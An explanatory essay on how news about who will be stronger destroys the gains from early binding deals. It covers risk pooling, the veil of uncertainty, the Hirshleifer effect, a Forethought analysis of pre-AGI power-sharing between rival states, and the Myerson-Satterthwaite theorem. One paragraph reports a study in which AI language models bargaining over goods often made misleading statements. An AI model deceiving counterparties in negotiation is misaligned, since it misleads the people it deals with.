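# How learning who will be stronger can destroy cooperative deals

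## What an early deal is, and what a bargaining position is

An early deal is a binding agreement that parties make while they are still uncertain which of them will be stronger. In mutual insurance, an everyday example, people pay into a common fund before anyone knows whose house will burn. Political founders do something similar when they write a constitution before the first election, and some writers on artificial intelligence have proposed that rival states agree to share power before either gains a decisive lead. In each case the parties are willing to share because they do not know who will win, and once they find out, the winner usually has no reason to sign.

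Economists, game theorists and political philosophers have worked on this problem, often under different names. A small example can introduce most of the ideas.

### Two people and 125 units

Ruth and Omar will receive 125 units of some resource between them. A fair coin will decide who gets 100 units and who gets 25. Each person's utility, a measure of how good an outcome is for them, is the square root of the number of units they get. So 100 units give a utility of 10 and 25 units give a utility of 5, which means that four times the resource is only twice as good.

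With no agreement, each expects ½ × 10 + ½ × 5 = 7.5 units of utility. If they agree before the toss to pool whatever they get and split it evenly, each ends up with 62.5 units however the coin lands, which gives a utility of √62.5, or about 7.91. Both therefore prefer to pool, even if neither is generous and they agree about the odds.

If the coin lands before they make a deal and Ruth wins the 100, her utility is 10. Pooling would cut it to 7.91, so she refuses. Omar can't offer her anything to change her mind, because every unit he wants has to come out of her share. Their tastes and the total of 125 units are the same as before the coin landed, when both of them wanted to pool.

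Ruth and Omar wanted the pool because they are risk-averse, meaning each prefers a guaranteed amount to a gamble with the same average. Pooling removes the spread and leaves each person's average at 62.5 units. The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the guaranteed amount that a person values as highly as the gamble. For the gamble each of them faces without the pool, it is 7.5 squared, or 56.25 units.

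That figure is also each person's bargaining position before the toss. A bargaining position is what a party can expect without a deal, and so the least it will accept. Ruth and Omar together need 112.5 units to match what they expect without a deal, and they have 125 to divide. The remaining 12.5 units are the surplus. Any guaranteed division that gives each of them more than 56.25 leaves both better off, whether it is an even split or 60 and 65.

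After the toss, the bargaining positions are 100 and 25, which add up to 125 and leave no surplus. Omar's minimum has fallen by 31.25 units, but Ruth's has risen by 43.75. The difference, 12.5 units, is the surplus that has disappeared.

How much there is to lose depends on how quickly extra units lose their worth:

| How a person values *x* units | Guaranteed amount as good as the gamble | Surplus before the toss | Surplus after the toss |
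|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to *x* (no risk aversion) | 62.5 | 0 | 0 |
| By the square root of *x* | 56.25 | 12.5 | 0 |
| By the logarithm of *x* | 50 | 25 | 0 |

The stakes can be far more lopsided than this. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) discusses agreements made before AI matches or exceeds human abilities across the board, and uses the phrase "early deals." In its example, two great powers each have even odds of controlling either 10,000 units of resources or 1. If both value resources by the logarithm, the gamble is worth only 100 guaranteed units to each, while an even split would give each 5,000, or fifty times as much. Much of that difference comes from the logarithm, though. Under the square-root rule, the same gamble is worth about 2,550 units, so the even split is only about twice as good as no deal. Risk aversion of either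 kind gives both powers a reason to share, but the strength of that reason depends on how they value very large holdings.

### Who knows what, and when

If Ruth and Omar agree before the toss to pool their units, Ruth, holding 100 units after it, would gain by breaking her promise. The agreement is therefore worth something to Omar only if there is commitment, an arrangement that makes each party keep its promise even when it would gain by breaking it. A court could provide commitment, as could a third party who holds both shares until the split. This is why the definition of an early deal includes the word "binding".

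Economists divide the timeline into three stages. Ex ante is the time before anyone learns anything. At the interim stage, each party has learned its own facts but not the other's. Ex post, everyone knows everything. *Subgame Perfect Implementation* (Moore and Repullo, 1988) gives an example. The members of a club design a constitution ex ante, before they know what they will want in future, and use it ex post to make decisions.

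The interim stage is needed because information can be private as well as public. If the coin lands in full view, the result is public information, which all parties receive together. If only Ruth peeks at it, she has private information, which one party knows and the other does not. In this example, seeing her own share also tells her Omar's, because there is only one coin. The interim stage becomes distinct if Ruth and Omar each have a coin, so that both might get 100 or both might get 25. Ruth would then know her own share but still have to guess Omar's.

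Whether an arrangement is good for everyone can depend on when it is judged, so people who disagree about whether an early deal is efficient may be judging it at different stages. The pool improves both people's prospects ex ante, but ex post it transfers 37.5 units from Ruth to Omar and leaves her worse off. Holmstrom and Myerson's *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information* (1983) generalizes this point. It compares six concepts of efficiency, which differ in when people's welfare is evaluated and whether their incentives are taken into account. Crawford's *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules* (1985) then studies how unequal information interacts with the timing of the parties' commitment.

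### The veil of ignorance and the veil of uncertainty

Philosophers have long tested whether rules are fair by asking what people would choose if they did not know which position in society they would hold. This thought experiment is called the veil of ignorance. The economist John Harsanyi used a version of it in the 1950s, in which the chooser has an equal chance of being anyone. The best-known version is in Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971), where the people choosing do not know their class, social status, intelligence, strength, psychological leanings or idea of a good life. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* explains, they keep their general knowledge of subjects such as economics and psychology, so they can work out how a set of rules would operate, but not which of them it would favour.

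The same entry compares Rawls with John Locke, the seventeenth-century philosopher, whose social contract has no veil. Locke's parties start with equal political rights, but they know their sex, race, talents and wealth. On the encyclopedia's reading, most of them could rationally give up their equal rights to gain the benefits of political society, and the result would be a constitutional monarchy in which only a small class of propertied white men can vote. So knowing one's position does not always prevent agreement. Locke's parties reach a deal because they still have a great deal to gain from living under a government, but the terms of the deal reflect their bargaining positions.

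Rawls called his original position "purely hypothetical", so an agreement reached there does not bind anyone as a signed contract does. Ronald Dworkin raised this as an objection. The usual reply is that the thought experiment was meant to help people work out what justice already requires of them, not to create obligations.

The veil of uncertainty is a real situation in which people know who they are but not how they will fare under the rules they are choosing. Buchanan and Tullock (1962) built their account of constitutions on it in the chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* of *The Calculus of Consent*, though the label came later. A citizen choosing a voting rule cannot predict whether he will win or lose each later vote. He expects to win some and lose some, so his own interest leads him to pick rules that work well for an average participant. Buchanan and Tullock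 compare him to a player who discusses the rules of a game before the cards are dealt. To back a partisan rule instead, he would have to foresee which issues will come up and how the votes on them will go, and persuade everyone else to accept the rule.

Ruth and Omar are behind a veil of uncertainty. Ruth knows that she is Ruth, and the only thing she doesn't know is the result of the toss. Anyone can put on the veil of ignorance at any time, even after the toss, by asking what she would have chosen had she not known. This may change her mind about what is fair, but her bargaining position stays at 100. The veil of uncertainty, by contrast, does set bargaining positions, and it lifts when news arrives, even if the parties are still negotiating.

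The veil can also be too thin to begin with. It is thicker for rules that cover many cases and last for many years, because their effects are hard to forecast. A dairy farmer who would fight a cut in milk subsidies might accept a general ban on price supports, because he can't easily tell how it would affect his income. The effects of many real proposals are easier to predict. A contributor to Liberty Fund's *Liberty Matters* (2013), an exchange of essays on Buchanan's work, doubted that his veil would often be thick enough to hide people's expected gains and losses under new rules. Buchanan and Tullock had conceded a severe version of this problem. Members of a dominant group who know they are dominant, like Ruth after the toss, would never, on purely economic grounds, choose rules that give everyone else an equal part in government.

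People make some real choices in nearly full ignorance. Vermeule (2001, *Yale Law Journal*) describes a decision that will mainly affect the chooser's distant descendants. If they are distant enough, she cannot predict what they will be like, so she does not know whose interests to favour even if she wants to favour her own line.

The evidence that a thicker veil makes people more willing to share is weaker than the argument for it. *Veilonomics* (Voigt, 2015) surveys the theoretical, experimental and empirical research, including work on whether thicker veils go with more redistribution, and finds the central conjectures of this literature unsatisfactory.

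### The unveiling hazard

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the general danger a name. An information hazard, as Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defines it, is a risk that arises from the spread of true information. One entry in his catalogue is the unveiling hazard. Some markets, and the support for some social policies, depend on a shared veil of ignorance, and lifting the veil can undermine them. (He borrows Rawls's phrase, but most of his examples concern real people who are uncertain about their own futures, which makes them cases of the veil of uncertainty.)

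His main example is insurance. Nobody would buy cover against a loss they know they will not suffer, and no company would sell cover against a loss it knows is coming, except at a premium higher than the payout. Insurance can therefore collapse even when both sides have the same information. He applies the same reasoning to politics. Elites might support a social safety net less if they knew for certain that neither they nor their children or grandchildren would ever need it. Support for free speech might weaken if most people could be sure that censors would never target their own opinions.

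News that makes the future predictable can do harm by preventing insurance, even if the only use of insurance is to reduce uncertainty about future income or welfare. Bostrom concedes too much when he writes that such news would then do no harm, because it would remove the need for insurance along with the possibility of it. He attributes the harm to the loss of the other things that insurance does, above all the transfer from the fortunate to the unfortunate. But if Ruth and Omar know that the coin will land before they can sign anything, each expects 7.5 units of utility before the toss, where the pool would have given 7.91. Both are worse off by their own standards, even if neither cares about redistribution. Economists call this loss the Hirshleifer effect. The news ends their uncertainty but does not protect either of them from ending up with 25 units.

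The unveiling hazard is broader than the subject of early deals, because it also covers cases where information destroys cooperation without revealing who is stronger. Bostrom includes the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or cheat. They may cooperate while they don't know which round is the last. Once they know, each has reason to cheat in the final round, and therefore in the round before it, and so on back to the start.

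### What learning does to a deal

The simplest effect of learning is to remove the wish to share. Ruth may sincerely think that an even split would be fair and regret that she and Omar did not sign in time, but she has 100 units, and sharing them would leave her 37.5 worse off.

Learning can also prevent agreement by creating secrets. Suppose that Ruth may have peeked at the coin, and Omar knows it. If she peeked, she will agree to pool only if she saw that she holds the 25, so her "yes" makes it more likely that Omar holds the 100 and would give units away by pooling. If Omar thinks the chance that she peeked is above about 28 per cent, her "yes" raises his own chance of holding the 100 from one half to more than 58 per cent. He then does better to keep his unknown share, so the deal fails even if Ruth never looked.

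Private information can block a trade that would benefit both sides. Bostrom lists this separately, as the information asymmetry hazard, and gives the standard example of used cars. Buyers who cannot tell a good car from a bad one offer a price that suits a bad one, so owners of good cars don't sell. An honest inspection would let the owner of a good car sell it, but a verified report of the coin would not help Ruth and Omar, because it would make the news public and eliminate the surplus.

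What a party thinks it deserves can also affect the bargaining. Ruth may come to regard the 100 units as rightfully hers, particularly if she can tell herself that skill had something to do with it. Rawls would disagree, because he holds that people cannot be said to deserve either their natural gifts or a fortunate starting place in society, but her belief can affect the bargaining whether or not he is right. Suppose the two could produce 10 extra units by combining their holdings after the toss, for a total of 135. There is a surplus again, and both gain from any split that leaves Ruth with more than 100 and Omar with more than 25. But Omar, who remembers that the coin could as easily have favoured him, may insist on half of the total, which would leave Ruth with 67.5. Ruth may insist that the extra units are due to her larger share and offer him only the 25 he already has. If neither gives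 way, they lose the 10 extra units, even though they have no secrets from each other and both could have gained.

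## How public news about who is stronger destroys the gains from a deal

Ruth and Omar both have worse prospects if the coin lands before they sign than if it lands afterwards. This can seem odd, because free information provably never worsens the prospects of a person who decides alone. The statistician I. J. Good published the best-known proof in 1967. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the idea further back, to an unpublished note by the philosopher Frank Ramsey, a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson and a 1954 book by the statistician Leonard Savage.

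### Why a lone chooser can't lose by looking

Suppose a farmer must plant either rice or millet, and wet and dry years are equally likely. Rice gives her a utility of 10 in a wet year and 0 in a dry one. Millet gives her 2 in a wet year and 6 in a dry one. If she has to plant without a forecast, she should choose rice, which has an expected utility of 5, compared with 4 for millet. If she can see a perfect forecast first, she will plant rice before a wet year and millet before a dry one, and her expected utility rises to ½ × 10 + ½ × 6 = 8.

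Good's proof makes this general. Write *k* for a possible result of looking and *j* for an act the chooser could take. Let f(j, k) be the probability of result *k* multiplied by the expected utility of act *j* given that result. If she acts without looking, she must pick one act to cover every result, so the most she can expect is

maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k).

If she looks first, she can pick the best act for each result separately, and she expects

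Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k).

Her expected payoff if she looks before choosing is at least as large as if she doesn't, because after every result she could still take the act she would have chosen without looking. It is strictly larger unless the same act is best whatever she sees.

Good assumes that the chooser maximizes expected utility, that she updates her beliefs by the rules of probability, and that looking does not itself reduce her utility. He also assumes that looking does not affect the events that determine how well her acts turn out. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the unqualified conclusion "clearly false" and examines what the proof assumes.

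The assumption of Good's theorem that matters most for deals is that the chooser has the same acts available after every result, and Ruth doesn't. Her two acts are keeping her units and pooling them, and pooling gives her a utility of 7.91 however the coin lands. If she could look at the coin and then decide for both of them, she would keep the 100 units when she won and impose the pool when she lost. Her expected utility would be ½ × 10 + ½ × 7.91, or about 8.95, which is better than pooling without looking, as Good's theorem implies. But she can't pool without Omar's consent, and he refuses when she has lost, which is the only case where she wants to pool. After a loss she can only keep her 25 units, so her expected utility with the news is 7.5, less than the 7.91 she would have got by pooling without looking.

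### Hirshleifer's corn market

According to Hatchondo's *The Value of Information with Heterogeneous Agents and Partially Revealing Prices* (2005), the economist Jacques Drèze was the first to see that information could have a negative value. The effect is named after Jack Hirshleifer, who worked it out for a whole market.

*The Private and Social Value of Information* (Hirshleifer, 1971) begins with a community of identical people who live on corn. Each has 100 units now and will have 200 next year if conditions are good (probability 0.6) or 80 if they are bad. A person's utility each year is the logarithm of the corn they eat. People can trade claims, which are promises of corn next year that pay out either only in good conditions or only in bad ones. Since everyone is in the same position, nobody trades, and each person's expected utility over the two years is 9.5370.

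Suppose one person secretly learns whether conditions will be good or bad. If they will be good, his claim to 80 units in bad conditions is worthless, but nobody else knows this, so he can sell it at the old price and buy claims to another 133.3 units in good conditions. If they will be bad, he makes the opposite trade. The prospect of this private news raises his expected utility to 10.2100. Good's theorem applies to him because his trades are too small to move prices and his options stay the same.

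If the whole community hears the news together, the price of the worthless claims immediately falls to zero. Nobody can sell them, so everyone eats their own harvest, and expected utility is 9.5370, the same as without the news. Hirshleifer concludes that such a community should pay nothing for a perfect forecast.

In this example the forecast is useless but harmless, because people with identical harvests have no risk to trade with each other. It does harm when their harvests differ. Suppose Ruth will harvest 100 units in a wet year and 25 in a dry one, while Omar will harvest 25 in a wet year and 100 in a dry one. If a market opens before anyone knows the weather, they can swap claims until each is sure of 62.5 units. If someone announces the weather before the market opens, one of them holds nothing that the other wants to buy. Hirshleifer calls the risk of losing out from the news distributive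 risk, and the expected announcement adds it to the risk in the weather itself. He concludes that a community of risk-averse people would pay an informed outsider to keep quiet until they had traded. Ruth and Omar would each pay up to 6.25 units, the difference between the 62.5 they could secure and the 56.25 that the gamble is worth to them.

The damage depends on whether the news arrives before or after people trade. If they trade first, the news neither harms nor helps them. Hatchondo quotes the economist Marshall, who concluded that news has "no value" once people have insured against its effects.

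Real cases are harder to interpret than the corn market. Hatchondo cites a survey of people whose relatives had an inherited form of breast and ovarian cancer. Of these, 57 per cent declined a free genetic test, partly for fear of losing health insurance. This fits Hirshleifer's argument, but people have other reasons to avoid such a test, and the percentage doesn't show how many declined because of insurance. In another case, the US Federal Reserve cut interest rates in January and April 2001 without waiting for its scheduled meetings. Banerjee and Seccia found unusually heavy trading in interest rate futures on the day before scheduled meetings, but not before the two surprise cuts. If some of the trading before meetings was insurance against a change in rates, the surprise cuts deprived people of it. Trading volumes alone can't show how much was insurance and how much was speculation.

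Schlee (2001), in *The value of information in efficient risk-sharing arrangements*, asked when better information hurts everyone. Economists often simplify an economy by treating its combined demand as that of a representative agent, one imaginary person who owns all its wealth. Schlee proves that where this simplification is accurate and people share risks in competitive markets, better information makes every real person worse off, but the representative agent is indifferent. Someone who owned all 125 of Ruth and Omar's units would have 125 units however the coin landed, so an economist who looked only at the total would miss the loss. Hatchondo lists two other conditions under which Schlee finds that better information typically hurts everyone: when the total carries no risk, as with Ruth and Omar, and when some of the people are risk-neutral.

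### Replacing later deals with their average

A short proof covers most of these cases without a market. Suppose that Ruth and Omar will divide a fixed total, T, and that they agree on how likely each piece of news is. News *k* arrives with probability qₖ, and Ruth then gets xₖ and Omar gets T − xₖ. The proof holds whether they reach this division by bargaining, by splitting the difference or by failing to agree at all.

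Before the news, work out Ruth's average share, x̄ = Σₖ qₖxₖ, and suppose they sign a contract that gives her x̄ and Omar T − x̄ whatever happens. They can always honour it, because the two amounts add up to T. Ruth is risk-averse, so she prefers a guaranteed x̄ to a gamble with the same average:

u(x̄) ≥ Σₖ qₖu(xₖ).

The inequality is strict unless her share would be the same whatever the news. Omar's average share is T − x̄, and by the same reasoning he prefers a guarantee of it. So for any set of divisions that depends on the news, there is a fixed division that both prefer before the news arrives.

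This also works when the odds and the division are uneven. If the coin gives Ruth an 80 per cent chance of the 100 units, her average without a deal is 85 and Omar's is 40. Both would rather have those amounts guaranteed than wait for the toss. Inconclusive news, such as a rumour that shifts the odds, will also do harm if it shifts the terms.

Gottardi and Rahi (2012) report in *Value of Information in Competitive Economies with Incomplete Markets* that Campbell (2004) reached a similar conclusion in a more general setting. He compared the outcomes possible with better and worse information, counting only those that people would still accept after the fact. For every outcome possible with better information, he found that worse information allows one that people prefer beforehand.

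### Two rivals whose odds shift

News about who will be stronger often comes in pieces, and a deal may still be possible after the first piece. Forethought's example of two great powers can show how much is lost at each step. The example was built for a proposal that the United States and China share resources before advanced AI makes one of them dominant. As before, the winner will hold 10,000 units and the loser 1, and both value units by the logarithm, here to base 10.

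Let *p* be the first power's chance of winning. A win gives it a utility of log₁₀(10,000) = 4 and a loss gives it log₁₀(1) = 0, so its expected utility without a deal is 4p. Its certainty equivalent is therefore 10^(4p) units. The second power's is 10^(4(1−p)). A deal has to give each of them at least that much, which leaves a surplus of

S(p) = 10,000 − 10^(4p) − 10^(4(1−p)).

| First power's chance of winning | Least it will accept | Least the second power will accept | Surplus |
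|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,689 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

A deal is possible at all of these odds, but the terms become more lopsided as the odds do. Both powers will accept an even split if the first one's chance of winning is between about 8 and 92 per cent. If its chance is 99 per cent, the first power demands at least 91 per cent of the total.

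A power that is behind might hope that waiting will help, since later news could bring the odds closer to even and make the surplus larger. Forethought's answer has two parts. If both powers hold the same reasonable beliefs, they can't expect the odds to drift in a particular direction, because they would already have allowed for any drift that they expected. Today's estimate of *p* therefore equals the average of tomorrow's possible estimates, a property that mathematicians call being a martingale. The other part is the shape of S(p). Its second derivative is

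S″(p) = −16(ln 10)² × (10^(4p) + 10^(4(1−p))),

which is always negative, so the curve bends downwards everywhere. On a curve of this shape, a move away from even odds costs more surplus than a move of the same size towards them adds. The average surplus after any news can't be larger than the surplus today.

If the first power has an 80 per cent chance of winning, for instance, the surplus is 8,409 units. News is due that is equally likely to move that chance to 70 or 90 per cent. The surplus would then rise to 9,353 or fall to 6,016, an average of about 7,685. The powers should therefore expect to lose some 724 units by waiting for the news, even though it is as likely to help the weaker side as to hurt it.

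However, Forethought finds that if the powers always split the surplus evenly, the weaker side wants to sign early and the stronger side has a reason to hold out. In the same example, a deal today gives the stronger side 5,789 units and the weaker side 4,211. If they wait, the stronger side will get either 6,989 or 5,308, a gamble it values the same as about 6,091 guaranteed units. The weaker side will get the remaining 3,011 or 4,692, which it values at about 3,759. So the stronger side gains about 300 units from delay and the weaker side loses about 450. If the weaker side gives up, say, 375 more units today, both prefer to sign. Forethought concludes that both powers should want an early deal whatever the current odds. This holds if they can bargain freely and bind themselves to the result. The stronger side may still delay if it hopes to extract more than 375.

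### How much of the loss comes from each piece of news

The surplus falls faster than the powers' prospects do. When news moves the odds from 50:50 to 90:10, the surplus drops by 3,784 units, but the powers still divide the full 10,000. Much of the missing surplus still goes to the stronger side, as part of the least it will accept. Before the news arrives, the prospect of it leaves both powers worse off because neither can count on an even share.

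We can measure that loss by calculating what the prospect is worth to each power before the news comes. Forethought doesn't do this calculation, but its formulas allow it. At even odds, an immediate deal gives each power 5,000 units. Suppose instead that news first moves the odds to 90:10, with an equal chance of favouring either power, and that they then sign a deal and split the surplus evenly. The stronger side gets about 6,990 units and the weaker side about 3,010. Before the news, neither power knows which side it will be on. With logarithmic utility, an even chance of the two amounts is worth the square root of their product, about 4,590 units.

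The same steps give the other figures in the table. The last column shows the results for powers that value a number of units at its square root. All figures are rounded to the nearest ten.

| Odds when the powers make the deal | Worth to each power beforehand, logarithm | Worth to each power beforehand, square root |
|---|---|---|
| 50:50 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 75:25 | 4,980 | 4,670 |
| 90:10 | 4,590 | 4,000 |
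| 99:1 | 2,050 | 3,000 |
| Certainty (no deal) | 100 | 2,550 |

With logarithmic utility, most of the loss occurs in the final approach to certainty. News that moves the odds to 90:10 causes only about 8 per cent of it. A power with a 90 per cent chance of winning still fears ending up with 1 unit so much that it will accept less than half the total, which leaves plenty for the other side. This suggests that rivals with moderately uneven odds can still gain from a deal.

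That reassurance depends on the logarithmic rule. Under the square-root rule, news that moves the odds to 90:10 already causes about 41 per cent of the total loss. The stronger side insists on at least 8,118 units, and the weaker side ends up with about 1,000. Nobody knows which rule, if either, describes how a government values very large holdings, so the table is a poor guide to how long real rivals can safely wait.

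The even split of the surplus matters just as much. Suppose that at 90:10 the stronger side could make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. It would offer the weaker side slightly more than 2.5 units and keep the rest. Under the logarithm, the prospect of a deal on those terms is worth only about 160 units to each power beforehand, so almost the entire loss would come with the first piece of news. Rivals therefore have much more reason to hurry if they expect the leader to take nearly all the gains than if they expect it to share them.

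### When the assumptions change

All of these losses come from risk aversion. If both powers valued each additional unit as much as the last, the first would accept no less than its average holding, about 10,000 × p, and the second would accept no less than the rest. There would be no surplus at any odds, so the news would have nothing to destroy. A power that cared only about total control might prefer the gamble to any division. But one risk-averse party is enough to create a surplus. At even odds, a risk-neutral power needs about 5,000 units to accept a deal and a power with logarithmic utility needs 100, which leaves about 4,900 for them to share.

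The averaging proof also requires shared beliefs, because Ruth's average and Omar's average add up to the total only if they use the same probabilities. If each of the two powers is 90 per cent sure that it will win, their minimums add up to 7,962 units and the surplus shrinks to 2,038. If each is 95 per cent sure, each demands 6,310 units and no deal is possible. Public news can then help, because a credible report that the odds are even would cut each side's demand to 100 units and create a surplus of 9,800. Neither power would foresee this benefit, since each expects such a report to prove the other wrong.

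Hatchondo describes a market where differences of belief block insurance in a similar way. Richer people, who can better bear risk, would normally insure poorer people by buying risky assets from them. But here the poorer people are more optimistic about those assets and so less willing to sell. More precise news encourages trade by bringing the two groups' beliefs closer together, but discourages it through the Hirshleifer effect. Welfare rises when the first effect is larger.

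Differences of belief can also make people pay for news that is worth little. In Hirshleifer's example, a horse race costs $100 to run, but knowing which horse is fastest is worth only $5 to society. An owner who is convinced that his horse will win expects to make $90 from betting, which doesn't cover the cost. Several owners, each convinced that his own horse will win, may still agree to stage the race together, although they can't all be right.

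The averaging proof also assumes a fixed total. If the total is uncertain, waiting for the news before making a deal still has no advantage, as long as the parties can write contracts that depend on how things turn out. They can write into an early contract whatever they would have agreed after each possible piece of news, so signing early gives them at least the same choices. Hirshleifer's identical farmers lose nothing from the forecast because each one's share of the harvest stays the same whatever the forecast is. The result changes if the news makes the total larger, for example by helping farmers choose what to plant. Hirshleifer accepts that public news is useful for this reason and weighs this gain against the distributive risk.

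Contracts that cover every outcome are a demanding requirement, and without them news can help even when it doesn't change the total. Suppose that two coins decide who gets the 100 units. Ruth gets them if the coins match and Omar gets them if they don't, but a court will only enforce contracts about the second coin. Before either coin lands, a bet on the second is useless because nobody knows whether heads will favour Ruth or Omar. If the first coin publicly lands heads, each still has an even chance of winning, but they now know that heads on the second coin will favour Ruth. She can promise to pay Omar 37.5 units if it lands heads, and he can promise to pay her the same if it lands tails. Each is then sure of 62.5 units, which they couldn't have guaranteed without the news.

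Gottardi and Rahi call this benefit the Blackwell effect, after the statistician David Blackwell, and contrast it with the Hirshleifer effect. They note that economists already knew that when people start without information and can trade claims on every outcome, public news before trading can't improve welfare. They show that when too many of those claims are missing, some change in information would typically make everyone better off and another would make everyone worse off. This matters for rivals who can't write a contract about "who wins" in general and have to settle for one about missiles, territory or revenue. They may benefit from learning which of these will determine their relative strength, as long as they don't also learn which side will have more of it.

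A different exception arises when some possibilities have never occurred to anyone. Economists call this unawareness. A person who is unaware of an event assigns it no probability, not even a low one, and so has no reason to insure against it. Galanis (2016), in *The value of information in risk-sharing environments with unawareness*, constructs examples where people share the same information and awareness and can trade in complete markets. In these examples, public news can make some people strictly better off at the expense of others, whereas in Hirshleifer's and Schlee's results it harms everyone. The averaging proof doesn't rule this out, since people can't average over events they have never thought of.

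## How private knowledge of one's position destroys the gains from a deal

Public news about who is stronger destroys a deal by eliminating its surplus, but private knowledge can prevent a deal that would still benefit both sides. This happens when each side holds out for better terms because the other doesn't know its position. Unlike the loss from the coin toss, this failure can happen to people who care only about their average gain.

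### A boat and two secret values

Suppose Ruth owns a boat and Omar might buy it. The boat's value to each of them is independent and equally likely to be any amount from $0 to $1,000. Each knows their own value but not the other's. They should trade whenever Omar values the boat more than Ruth does, which happens half the time. If they always did, the average gain would be one-sixth of $1,000, or about $167, counting cases without a trade as zero.

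In one simple form of bargaining, Ruth and Omar each write down a price at the same time. If Omar's price is at least as high as Ruth's, he buys the boat at the midpoint of the two. Ruth has a reason to ask for more than the boat is worth to her, since that raises the midpoint, and Omar has a reason to offer less than it is worth to him. The economists Chatterjee and Samuelson found an equilibrium of this game, a pair of strategies in which neither side can do better by changing only its own. Ruth asks for two-thirds of her value plus $250, and Omar offers two-thirds of his plus $83. If the boat is worth $400 to her and $600 to him, she asks for $517 and he offers $483, so they don't trade, even though the boat is worth $200 more to him. In this equilibrium, they trade only when Omar values the boat at least $250 more than Ruth does.

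No cleverer procedure would fix this. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, considered every possible set of bargaining rules for one buyer and one seller who are risk-neutral and have independent private values. They assumed that each side's value could fall anywhere in some range and that the two ranges overlap, so neither side can be sure that a trade is worthwhile. They proved that no rules can then meet all of these conditions:

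- The object changes hands whenever the buyer values it more, and only then.
- Each side, knowing its own value, expects to do at least as well as it would without a deal.
- Nobody from outside adds money.

The proof begins with a simplification called the revelation principle. Whatever the bargaining rules are, Ruth and Omar could each tell a go-between their true value and let the go-between play their strategies for them. The outcome would be the same, and neither would gain by lying to the go-between. So it is enough to study rules under which both tell the truth.

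Telling the truth has to pay. If Omar's value is slightly above *v*, he could claim that it is exactly *v*. He would get the boat as often as a buyer with that value, on the same terms, and would enjoy slightly more value each time. To keep him honest, his expected gain must therefore rise with his value, at a rate equal to his chance of getting the boat. If the boat always goes to whoever values it more, that chance is *v*. His expected gain can't be negative even when his value is 0, because he could walk away. At a value of *v*, it must then be at least

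∫₀ᵛ t dt = v²/2.

This averages 1/6 over all of Omar's possible values. By the same reasoning, Ruth must also expect at least 1/6 on average. Together they need 1/3, but trade creates only 1/6. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that an outsider would have to supply the missing 1/6, a subsidy as large as the entire gain from trade.

Without a subsidy, some worthwhile trades have to fail. Myerson and Satterthwaite calculate that the best possible rules transfer the boat only when Omar's value exceeds Ruth's by at least 1/4, as happens in the game where both write down a price. The average gain is then 9/64, or about $141, which is 84 per cent of the full $167. About 44 per cent of the worthwhile sales don't happen, but only 16 per cent of the gain is lost because those sales have the least to gain.

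The loss can be larger with other distributions of values, but McAfee (2007), in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms*, finds that private information destroys at most half of the full gains if the seller's median value is below the buyer's. With a fixed price, each side can only accept or refuse, so neither gains by lying about its value. For Ruth and Omar, a fixed price of $500 would give an average gain of 1/8, or three-quarters of the total.

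The theorem requires the two ranges to overlap. If the boat were worth at most $400 to Ruth and at least $600 to Omar, they could agree on $500 without learning anything more about each other. Gaps in the possible values can also prevent lost trades. In an example from Myerson and Satterthwaite, the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3. A fixed price of 2 then produces every worthwhile trade. But if there is even a small chance of each value in between, no procedure can do so.

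Bargainers may also fail to use private information as theory predicts. In *Used Car Salesbots*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had pairs of AI language models bargain over cheap goods such as rice and soap, testing five models with 80 trials of each in every condition. In some trials one side knew both values and the other knew only its own. Game theory predicts that the informed side can take most of the gain, but with all five models the uninformed side took more, 58 to 70 per cent when buying and 62 to 68 per cent when selling. This happened because the informed side made concessions towards the uninformed side's ambitious opening prices. The informed models often made misleading statements, but these didn't win them better terms. The study doesn't test Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem, because the good was always worth more to the buyer and almost every trial ended in a deal.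 It shows only that the uninformed side isn't necessarily at a disadvantage in dividing a gain that is certain to exist.

The theorem concerns the sale of a single object, but the problem is more general. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi-Asset Bilateral Trading*, Figueroa (2026) discusses negotiations over several issues at once, including labour contracts and international agreements, and describes unequal information as a serious obstacle to deals that would benefit both sides.

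### Signing before either side knows

Ruth and Omar could get the full 1/6 if they signed a contract before either learned what the boat was worth to them. The economists d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet showed how to write such contracts by dropping the requirement that each side still want to take part after learning its own value.

In this case the contract could work as follows. After learning their values, Ruth and Omar both report them, and the boat goes to whoever reports the higher one. Whether or not the boat changes hands, Omar pays Ruth

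1/4 + (v₂² − v₁²)/2,

where v₁ is the value she reports and v₂ is the value he reports. If Ruth's value is $400 and Omar's is $600, he gets the boat and pays $350.

Neither gains by lying, because each pays for the average loss that their own report imposes on the other. When Omar reports v₂, he gets the boat whenever Ruth values it less than that, and her average loss is v₂²/2. He therefore wants to win the boat only when it is worth more to him than to her. Ruth pays for keeping it by the same rule.

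Before they learn their values, Ruth and Omar each expect to gain 1/12, or about $83, so both are willing to sign. Once Omar knows his own value, he expects a gain of v₂²/2 − 1/12, which is negative if the boat is worth less than about $408 to him. Once Ruth knows hers, she expects a loss if the boat is worth more than about $592 to her. If they had waited to sign until each knew their own value, Omar would have refused the same contract in the first case and Ruth in the second.

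Holmstrom and Myerson's distinction between stages explains how the contract can be efficient but unacceptable to someone who has yet to sign. Ex ante, it gives Ruth and Omar the largest possible average total gain, 1/6. At the interim stage, a low-value Omar would rather have no contract. Still, no change to the contract could benefit both of them at every value they might have, because it would raise their average total gain above 1/6. Ex post, Ruth may lose even from a trade that was worth making. If she sells a boat worth $400 to her for $350, she loses $50 and Omar gains $250.

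Both parties have to commit to the contract before they learn what the boat is worth to them. If Omar learns that it is worth only $100 to him, he expects to lose about $78 under the contract and would pay to escape it. A court can enforce the payments using only the parties' reports and the formula, without knowing the boat's true value to either of them.
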